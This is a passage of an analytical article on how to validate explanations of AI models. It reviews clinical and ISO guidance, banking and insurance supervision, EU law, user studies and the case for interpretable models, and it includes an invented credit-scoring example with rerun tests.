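MI-CLAIM is a checklist for clinical AI studies that Norgeot and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers following it report how they examined their model, for example with saliency maps, and discuss how the findings relate to the model's performance. The checklist doesn't set a standard for the result of the examination, so a study can satisfy these items with an explainer that fails the rerun test.

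*Guidelines and evaluation of clinical explainable AI in medical image analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets five criteria for explanations. An explanation should take a form clinicians understand and be relevant to how they make decisions. The explainer should be truthful to the model and quick enough to use. The fifth criterion is informative plausibility, meaning that when an explanation looks wrong to a doctor, the doctor should have good reason to doubt the prediction. Jin and colleagues tested 16 common heat-map explainers on two imaging tasks and judged them unfit for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

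Informative plausibility is a better criterion than whether an explanation looks right, because one can test whether explanations look worse when the model is wrong. But a meaningless explainer could still meet it. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do very well, so the separate criterion for truthfulness is essential. Stability is not one of the five criteria.

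### ISO/IEC TS 6254

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). They use technical specifications for subjects that aren't ready for a full standard. TS 6254 describes methods for making AI systems explainable and gives guidance on which methods suit which purposes, from a system's design to its retirement.

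The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC treats the explainer as a component of the system, with its own steps for development, evaluation and deployment. This is helpful because the explainer can then be validated separately from the model. The clause on evaluating the explainer takes up about two pages. The draft covers continuous validation, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement together on a single page.

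The scope and definitions set no threshold for stability or anything else, and ISO/IEC present the whole document as guidance. A lender that wants to cite the evaluation clause has to buy the full text for 204 Swiss francs, and that text may not set a threshold either.

The draft defines neither stability nor faithfulness. The nearest term is "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. An annex on limitations has headings for human biases, overly persuasive explanations, security and presentation, but none for instability.

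The draft specification also defines an explanation more loosely than a lender might expect. It distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision, from a justification, which would be enough to reach the decision but need not have affected it. Both count as explanations once they are expressed in a way that people understand. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but her low income would have been enough for a refusal by itself. A letter citing only her income would be unfaithful, but it would give a justification and so count as an explanation under the draft. Shanklin and colleagues read American law as requiring a rationale in a notice of reasons. A lender that adopts the specification should say which of the two its letters contain.

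### Guidance for banks and insurers

Financial supervisors have long had rules for managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) ask how well these rules suit AI. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published the paper in September 2025 as Occasional Paper 24, but the views are the authors' own.

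They list five limits of explainers:

- Explanations may not reflect the model's actual decision.
- Small changes to the input can produce drastically different explanations.
- Explanations may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly. The others imply it, for instance by requiring independent validators to assess whether a model is conceptually sound. Riskier models get closer scrutiny, and a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest explainability requirements.

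The documents also differ on models bought from outside suppliers. American guidance allows a bank that lacks full information to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The Emirati standards forbid a bank to consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. The rules require firms to follow a set process when a model changes, but they don't make clear what counts as a change for an AI model that updates itself. This affects explanations too, since retraining can change them. Most of the rules also don't distinguish between explanations for managers, supervisors and customers.

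Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, supervisors could require:

- frequent stability and repeatability tests, including by third parties
- continuous monitoring of the model's outputs
- stronger data governance and human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations

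For models that calculate a bank's capital requirements, they suggest restricting AI to certain types of exposure or setting a stricter minimum for the result.

The stability tests on this list check whether the model's *outputs* stay consistent, but the instability the paper lists as a limit is in the explanations. A model's outputs can easily stay consistent while its explanations change, as happened with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's photograph of a bull mastiff. A supervisor who adopts the proposal should add a test of whether the explanations stay consistent too.

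A footnote in the paper also misdescribes LIME, saying that it gives higher weights to risk factors whose altered values produce results closer to the original. LIME actually gives higher weights to altered copies of the input that are closer to the original. Anyone who followed the footnote would rank a feature highly because changing it made no difference, which is the same reversal as in the Madagascar audit. This error lends some support to the argument by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that supervisors need more training to understand what firms tell them about explainability.

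Insurance supervisors have gone further by naming particular explainers. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize it, insurers could allow a complex model only if it is used with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognizing the limits of these tools. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. Where a very complex model can't be explained well enough, insurers should add human oversight and other safeguards, and document them.

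An insurer can meet the condition about tools just by running SHAP, even with K-Means background data, which gives repeatable explanations that can be far from those computed with the full data. The condition would mean more if the insurer also had to show that the tool had passed a rerun test and a faithfulness test on the insurer's own model.

The insurance paper's sample explanation for a customer attributes the premium mainly to driving history (40%), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). SHAP scores can be positive or negative, so the customer can't tell from these percentages whether her location raised or lowered her premium. An insurer should also check how much the figures change between runs before printing them.

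### What EU law requires

The EU rules that matter most to a lender are the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act. Only the right of access clearly applies to credit scoring today.

The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person must receive an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court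 suggested that it could be enough to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides what the person may see.

The Court didn't prescribe a test, but an explanation of what the company "actually applied" has to be faithful. If two runs of SHAP produced different reasons for the same refusal, a lender would struggle to argue that letters based on each run both met this standard. SHAP scores are also a poor basis for the kind of statement the Court suggested, because they don't necessarily show whether a different income would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation does show this, and the lender can check it by running the model again with the changed income.

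Article 13 of the AI Act applies to suppliers of high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output. Where applicable, its instructions must include information that helps explain the output.

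The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Article 13 of the AI Act to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Article 13 applies from 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 13 is in section 2.

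One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A high-risk system that meets the EU's official harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. TS 6254 isn't a harmonised standard, so a lender that follows it doesn't get this presumption.

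Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must give the explanation, but relies on what the supplier provides under Article 13, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The guide adds that the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part. The right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient can't use it to demand an explanation of a diagnosis from most AI medical devices.

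The date for Article 86 is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions. Article 86 isn't one of them, so it appears to apply already. But the timetable postpones the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the supplier's duty to provide information. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. A cautious lender would prepare now to give explanations, particularly as the GDPR may require them anyway.

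Neither article mentions repeating an explanation, altering the input or retraining the model. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but this applies to the system's performance, not the stability of its explanations. Article 9 requires suppliers to test systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. A supplier could include the top-k overlap between repeated explanations as one of these measures, but the Act doesn't require this.

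### Comparing the documents

The table leaves out narrower proposals, such as the Trust Score and the counterfactual protocol with eight kinds of model change.

| Document | What it examines | Pass mark for explanations | Who applies it, and when | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-12 | Twelve properties of explanations | None | Researchers, when choosing measures | A review of published papers |
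| Quantus | Feature attributions, with 27 measures | None | Developers, after training the model | Comparisons of explainers |
| OpenXAI | Faithfulness and stability, with 11 measures | None | Researchers, when comparing explainers | Comparisons of explainers |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | 41 groups of measures | None; suggests random baselines | Researchers and developers, when choosing measures | 362 papers |
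| MI-CLAIM | How a study examined its model | None | Authors and reviewers, at publication | Expert opinion |
| Clinical guidelines (Jin and colleagues) | Five criteria, including truthfulness | None that applies to every task | Developers and clinicians, before clinical use | 16 explainers on two tasks |
| TS 6254 | Explainability throughout a system's life | None in its scope or definitions | Developers, users and auditors, at every stage | Expert consensus |
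| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Supervisors' rules for models | None | Supervisors, when revising the rules | A review of six documents |
| Insurance supervisors' paper | Insurers' use of AI | None | Insurers and supervisors, before and during use | Supervisors' consensus |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | Information for users and affected people | None | Suppliers before sale; lenders on request | Legislation |

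None of this evidence shows that following the document helps people make better decisions. A trial could check this by giving one group of loan officers explanations from an explainer that had passed a set of tests, a second group explanations from one that had failed, and a third group placebic explanations. If the first group didn't catch more of the model's mistakes than the other two, the tests would be measuring something that doesn't help loan officers.

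### Could one standard cover every use?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators need common measures. Without them, any explanation is acceptable, and a company can adjust an evaluation's settings until its preferred explainer does well. This risk is real, since stability and faithfulness results can both depend heavily on such settings.

They also give the opposing view, that medical imaging and financial auditing need such different things from an explanation that a universal set of measures is unrealistic and could hold back innovation. As a compromise, they propose core benchmarks for faithfulness and stability, additional measures for each field, and a role for expert judgement.

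Opponents of a single standard are right about pass marks. For example, a rule requiring the same explanation before and after retraining would be right for advice about how to get a loan but wrong for notices that give the reasons for a decision.

Requiring a common measure of faithfulness would also be premature. The usual measures can rank the same two explanations differently, so a regulator's choice of measure would partly determine which explainers comply. Developers would then build explainers to score well on that measure. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure may stop being reliable once people optimize for it. Some counterfactual methods already include the evaluation measure in their search.

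The rerun test is the best candidate for a common requirement because any difference it finds comes from the explainer, regardless of how the explanation is used. A regulator could require every lender to report how often a listed reason changes over ten runs with new seeds, and set a separate acceptable rate for each use. Lenders would also have to report their background data, because they could otherwise get perfect repeatability by summarizing that data with K-Means.

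A common standard would need careful wording. Seth and Sankarapu describe randomization measures as checking that an explanation stays stable under small changes, and cite Adebayo and colleagues as an example. But in the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, a good explanation should change when the model's weights are randomized. A standard based on the mistaken description would favor guided backpropagation, which fails the weight test because its explanations stay largely the same.

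Seth and Sankarapu also want measures that nobody can manipulate through the choice of settings. This is probably impossible, since even top-k overlap depends on k. Fixing and publishing the settings before the test would remove most of the opportunity to manipulate the result.

### Do informative explanations require a simple model?

Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine-learning theorist at the University of Tübingen, has a more fundamental objection. She is due to give an invited talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, on 9 December 2026 about what the theory of explanations means for the AI Act. According to the abstract, most widely used post-hoc explanations are informative only if the model is already simple, which calls into question their use for complex models in a legal context.

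The underlying paper, which she wrote with Günther and colleagues, evaluates explanations by what they rule out about the model's predictions on other inputs. It covers counterfactuals and anchors, as well as the results for SHAP and gradients described earlier. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £40,000", together with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

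| Explanation | Informative for a model of unlimited complexity? | What would make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | A limit on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP | No | A known maximum depth, for a decision tree |
| Counterfactual that works but may not be the smallest change | No | Its score, and a limit on how fast scores change |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the smallest change | Yes | Nothing more |
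| Anchor that holds for 95% of people | No | A known maximum depth, for a decision tree |
| Anchor that holds for everyone | Yes | Nothing more |

An applicant earns £20,000 and has £60,000 saved, and the lender requires the smaller of the two to reach £40,000. If the lender tells her only that an income of £42,000 would have been enough, she can't conclude anything about £41,000 or £43,000, because a sufficiently complicated model could refuse both.

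Now suppose the lender also tells her that an income of £42,000 would give her a score of 2.1, where approval requires 2, and that the score never changes by more than the larger of the changes in income and savings, measured in units of £20,000. She can then work out that she would still get the loan if her income fell £2,000 short, because her score would drop by at most 0.1. If the lender instead guarantees that raising her income by £20,000 is the smallest change that works, she knows that any smaller change would fail. In practice, counterfactual methods use searches that may not find the smallest change.

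SHAP can be uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues give an example using a class of simple step functions and data in which two features are equal for everyone, as with the lender whose past applicants all had savings equal to their income. SHAP queries the model on combinations of values that no applicant has, and the model's outputs on those combinations can be anything without affecting a real decision.

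The definition is strict. Suppose a lender's score is the sum of one function of income and another of savings. SHAP then reports exactly how far each function is above or below its average for this applicant. This seemingly good explanation counts as uninformative if the functions can have any number of steps, because the score could jump at an income £1 higher. The definition covers only what someone can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work. They also regard being informative as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

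A validator is in a better position than the definition assumes, because they have the model and can test it. If they check enough random cases and find no misleading explanations, they can be highly confident that such explanations are rare. This falls short of certainty, which few legal or medical decisions require.

The objection is more serious for the applicant because she has only the letter. If the law requires only an account of this one decision, the letter doesn't have to include anything about other inputs. But the Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is information about other inputs. If EU law requires that information, a letter that contains only SHAP scores for a complex model won't provide it.

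Von Luxburg proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to explanations. The lender could write, "With savings of at least £40,000, you would have been approved at any income of £40,000 or more." The lender would have to verify this for the whole range, which is easy for this model and hard for a large neural network.

Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it is known to be stable around the applicant's input. Testing a sample of altered applications can't establish that stability with certainty, but a certified bound can, if the model has one.

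## Deciding whether to deploy an explainer

An explainer can pass every technical test and still not help the people who read its explanations. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis even when the explanation shows the error, and an applicant may draw a false conclusion from an accurate letter explaining a decision. Before deployment, the validator also has to test whether the explanations help readers with the intended task.

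In a randomized study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the model was systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions. Working alone, clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

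| AI model | Change in accuracy, predictions only | Change in accuracy, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations might still undo more than half the harm. In the study, most of the harm remained even though the explanations revealed the model's flaw, as faithful explanations should. They highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

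### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often people accept an AI's correct answers and how often they correct its wrong ones. In each of ten visual puzzles, 100 students tried to find the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. Some of the 80 also saw a written explanation from a language model, a heat map, or the AI's probability for each option.

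Students who read the written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors (about 13 of 80), while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). The differences across conditions were not significant in the revised paper (p = .055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many couldn't have corrected a wrong answer even if they had doubted it. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called *The Persuasion Paradox* and was retitled in August 2026, so readers may still meet the stronger claim elsewhere.

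A separate experiment with 27 students gives better evidence that explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy. The students were 37.0% accurate alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

The pattern reversed when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from an American law school admission test. Students who saw written explanations were 72.5% accurate, well above the AI's 60%. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0% for students who saw probabilities. The error-correction result is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. A likely reason for the reversal is that readers can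 check a verbal argument against the text of the question, but can't easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern. The experiments can't confirm this, because the task, the AI model and the explanations all differed between them.

Studies of doctors are just as mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who read step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another group saw a list of five possible diagnoses. When the top suggestion was wrong, they followed it 63 to 80% of the time.

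Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. Their figures don't support this well, because radiologists followed wrong advice 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 25 to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The advantage of step-by-step explanations held after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the comparison was limited to cases in which the AI's advice was equally right or wrong in every format.

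*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the thirteen that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

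Even similar explainers can produce different results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of 116 clinicians. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them got worse. Outside medicine, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance on AI advice by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, without measurably reducing people's ability to override bad advice.

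A lender can't predict from these results whether its explanations will help, so it has to run its own test. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing predictions shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty, while recording when users override the AI. A lender could do this with loan officers, using old applications that include some the model is known to have gotten wrong.

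A refused applicant has no prediction to correct, so her letter needs a different test. The lender can give the letter to people like her and ask what they conclude from it, for example whether paying off debts would have changed the decision. It can then run the model to check whether they are right.

### An invented credit decision

In this hypothetical case, a lender wants each refusal letter to name the main reason for the refusal. The lender uses an XGBoost model and explains each refusal using Tree SHAP with 100 background rows, which are redrawn for each run. Before testing, the lender decides that if it runs the explainer ten times for each refused applicant, the main reason may change for at most 5% of them.

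It tests a random sample of 300 of them, and the leading reason changes for 36, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 16%. The whole interval is above 5%, so the explainer fails.

The developers repeat the runs with one fixed set of background rows, and every change disappears. Tree SHAP doesn't sample subsets of features, so the random choice of rows must have caused the changes. The developers then compare the gap between each applicant's top two scores with how much that gap varies between runs. For one applicant, debt scores 0.010 higher than income on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.008. If the variation is roughly normal, income ranks first in about 11% of runs, and the chance of at least one reversal in ten runs is about 67%.

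Using 2,000 rows instead of 100 divides that standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}$, to 0.0018, which makes a reversal for this applicant extremely unlikely. It corrects 22 of the 36 cases. In the other 14, the top two scores are almost tied. Eleven of these ties are between "total debt" and "monthly repayments", which carry nearly the same information, so the lender adds the two scores together and reports "debt". The remaining three cases still change. Fixing the random seed would have hidden all 36 failures without making the explanations more reliable.

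**Retest.** Three failures in 300 is too optimistic an estimate, because the developers designed the repair by studying those same applicants. The lender therefore tests the repaired explainer on 300 new applicants and allows at most eight failures. An explainer with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this test only about 3% of the time. The repaired explainer passes, failing for six applicants, or 2%, with an interval of about 1 to 4%.

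The lender also has to count how many times it runs the test. An explainer with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 3% chance of passing one such test, but about a 16% chance of passing at least one of five.

The repair changed the explanations, so the lender repeats the faithfulness tests, altering both debt features together. Finally, it shows 120 people a letter from a case in which paying off every debt would not have been enough, and 40 of them conclude that it would have been. The lender approves using the explainer to choose the leading reason, but holds back the letter until a new wording passes a test with new readers.

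| Entry in the record | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Naming the leading reason for a refusal, not giving advice |
| Versions | The saved model, preprocessing, explainer settings and software |
| First test | 36 of 300 failed against a pass mark of 5% |
| Cause | Random background rows, and two overlapping debt features |
| Repair | 2,000 rows, and one combined score for debt |
| Retest | Second attempt: 6 of 300 new cases failed |
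| Reader test | 40 of 120 misread the letter, and a new wording is due |
| Known limits | Near ties remain, and nobody has tested the second and third reasons |
| Decision | Explainer approved, letter held, with the validator's name and the date |

The record should also include the background rows or seed used for each letter, so that an auditor can reproduce it. The validator shouldn't be one of the developers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that supervisors' guidelines already require this independence for banks' models.

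### Options when an explainer fails

Repair is the natural choice when the diagnosis finds a fault in the explainer, as it did here. But adding background rows can't help if the explainer measures the wrong thing, however precisely, as when applicants will use SHAP scores as advice.

A lender can instead show users how much an explanation varies. This helps a loan officer, who can treat "debt came first in six of ten runs" as a reason to look at the application again, but it does little for an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) gives some evidence from chatbots about how people react to confidence labels. Participants in interviews consistently wanted AI systems to communicate confidence, but in an experiment, a high-confidence label on a wrong answer reduced trust more than a low-confidence label on a right one. Users could easily mistake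 "ten of ten runs" for a sign that the decision is correct, so the label has to state that the runs measure only whether the explanation is repeatable.

It often makes sense to use the explainer only for internal debugging, because an engineer can check a doubtful explanation by running the model. The lender must then keep the charts out of letters and customer calls. It also needs engineers who know which features should matter, since the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw irrelevant features highlighted and mostly didn't recover from the model's errors.

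Withholding explanations can have little effect on accuracy. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions improved the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain. Where the law requires reasons for a refusal, though, a lender that doesn't deploy an explainer has to find another way to give accurate ones.

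The model's probabilities can also be used to decide when a person should take over. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle study would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer otherwise. Students who saw the probabilities were 60.5% accurate. The researchers derived this rule afterwards from the same students' answers, so it needs to be tested with new people.

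### The case for an interpretable model

The remaining option is to replace the model with one that people can understand directly. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this should be the first choice wherever a decision can seriously harm someone.

Her central argument is that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. So every separate explanation is inaccurate somewhere. An explainer that is right 90% of the time gives one loan applicant in ten a wrong explanation, and neither the applicants nor the lender can tell which explanations are wrong. When something goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

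An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But criminal history and age correlate with race, so a model that never uses race could produce the same pattern.

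Complicated models also make practical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, although they could see the omission at once in a transparent model.

Rudin argues that complex models usually aren't much more accurate than simpler ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income and debt, so accuracy is usually not a good reason to accept these problems. On records from Broward County in Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. When Rudin worked on predicting failures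 in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, but thinks a flawed decision is worse. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A lender can do this without waiting for a regulator, and it is the best way to find out whether the complex model is worth explaining.

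The argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that try to summarize a model. A narrower statement, such as "an income of £40,000 would have been enough", can be exactly true without reproducing the model, and the lender can check it. Such statements are incomplete because, as Rudin objects, the smallest change may differ from person to person and the model lacks information about their circumstances, but this does not make them false.

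### How much accuracy does interpretability cost?

COMPAS is a weak test of the claim about accuracy. Rudin notes that it isn't a machine-learning model and would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy didn't improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that simple models match the best complex ones.

Later benchmarks are more informative. Many include the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds them up, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of features. A lender's model might look like this, with curves $g$ and $h$ and a term $k$ for one pair:

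$$\text{score} = \text{constant} + g(\text{income}) + h(\text{debt}) + k(\text{age}, \text{savings})$$

A person can plot every term in an explainable boosting machine and see exactly how it affects the score. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares this type of model with tree ensembles by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real datasets, the explainable boosting machine averaged 0.9080 and LightGBM, a leading tree ensemble, averaged 0.9094. More compact rule-based models did somewhat worse.

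*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* found that the explainable boosting machine performed at least as well as XGBoost. On Lending Club data, ten features did about as well as all 86. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found the explainable boosting machine no worse than any alternative, within a margin set in advance. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, a neural network pretrained to handle new tables of data, took over 19 minutes.

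The performance objection still has some force. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on another pretrained network for tables, every method in the top ten of the TabArena benchmark is either a network of this kind or a highly optimized system that builds models automatically. TabPFN-3.5 leads one of these automated systems by 130 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 68% of comparisons, but it doesn't show how large the wins are. A large lender might profit from a small gain in accuracy, so it should measure how much money the gain is worth on its own loans.

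Sparse models can also be slow to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, calls this an "interpretability tax".

Replacing a model with an interpretable one is harder for text and images. Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but replies that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes using a language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network, an explicit map of how variables depend on each other, to reason from those facts. People could then inspect and challenge the reasoning. However, the language model could still misread a fact, such as an applicant's income, and Leonelli calls this extraction step the least certain part of the design.

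Madsen and colleagues instead build interpretability into the language model. The resulting loss in performance stayed small and roughly constant as they increased computing power a thousandfold. This suggests that interpretability needn't reduce performance more in larger models, though the evidence comes from a company that develops such models.

### Interpretable models aren't unique either

Even if a lender uses an interpretable model, the reasons an applicant gets can depend on which one it chooses. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, built 92 versions of an explainable boosting machine that predicts bicycle rentals. The versions had comparable accuracy, but some left out the weekday or the wind speed. The lender's income and savings models described earlier were just as transparent, and they gave the same applicant different reasons.

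It is easier to check whether near-optimal models give different explanations when the models are simple. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can list all the near-optimal models for some kinds of decision trees, sparse additive models and scoring systems, but not for neural networks. A lender that uses one of these scoring systems could therefore count how many near-optimal versions would give an applicant a different reason for the decision, and publish why it chose the version it uses.

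Even with an interpretable model, the leading reason for a denial can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose an additive model gives a denied applicant −0.3 for income and −0.2 for debt, relative to the average applicant, so income is the leading reason. If approved applicants average +0.1 for income and +0.4 for debt, she falls short of them by 0.4 on income and 0.6 on debt, and debt becomes the leading reason. Both calculations are exact, with no sampling noise or approximation, but the lender still has to choose a comparison, test what happens after retraining and check what readers conclude.

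### When to validate again

A validation covers one model, one explainer and one population. The lender should decide in advance which changes reopen it.

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The lender retrains or replaces the model | Which features matter, and how close their scores are | All the technical tests |
| The applicants change (data drift) | How common unstable cases are | The rerun and faithfulness tests, on recent cases |
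| The lender changes the background data | Whom SHAP compares each applicant with | The rerun and faithfulness tests, and a comparison with the old explanations |
| A software update | Default settings and calculations | Saved cases, then all technical tests if any result differs |
| A new wording or audience | What readers conclude | The reader test |

Data drift is easy to miss because it can happen without anyone changing the model or the explainer. Suppose the leading reason is unstable for 1% of refused applicants who are employees and 9% of those who are self-employed. If one refused applicant in ten is self-employed, the overall rate of instability is 1.8%. If that share rises to half, the rate rises to 5%.

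To check software updates, the lender can save a few hundred cases with their background rows and explanations. Tree SHAP should reproduce those explanations almost exactly after an update, so the lender should investigate any larger difference. A similar check on Kernel SHAP would have caught the change in its default settings described earlier.

A small monthly check can catch changes that nobody noticed. Suppose the lender in the invented case repeats the rerun test on 50 recent refusals each month and raises an alarm if three or more fail. If the failure rate has returned to 12%, the alarm goes off about 95% of the time. If it is still 2%, each check has an 8% chance of a false alarm, or about one a year. After an alarm, the lender runs the full test on 300 new cases before deciding whether to suspend the explainer.
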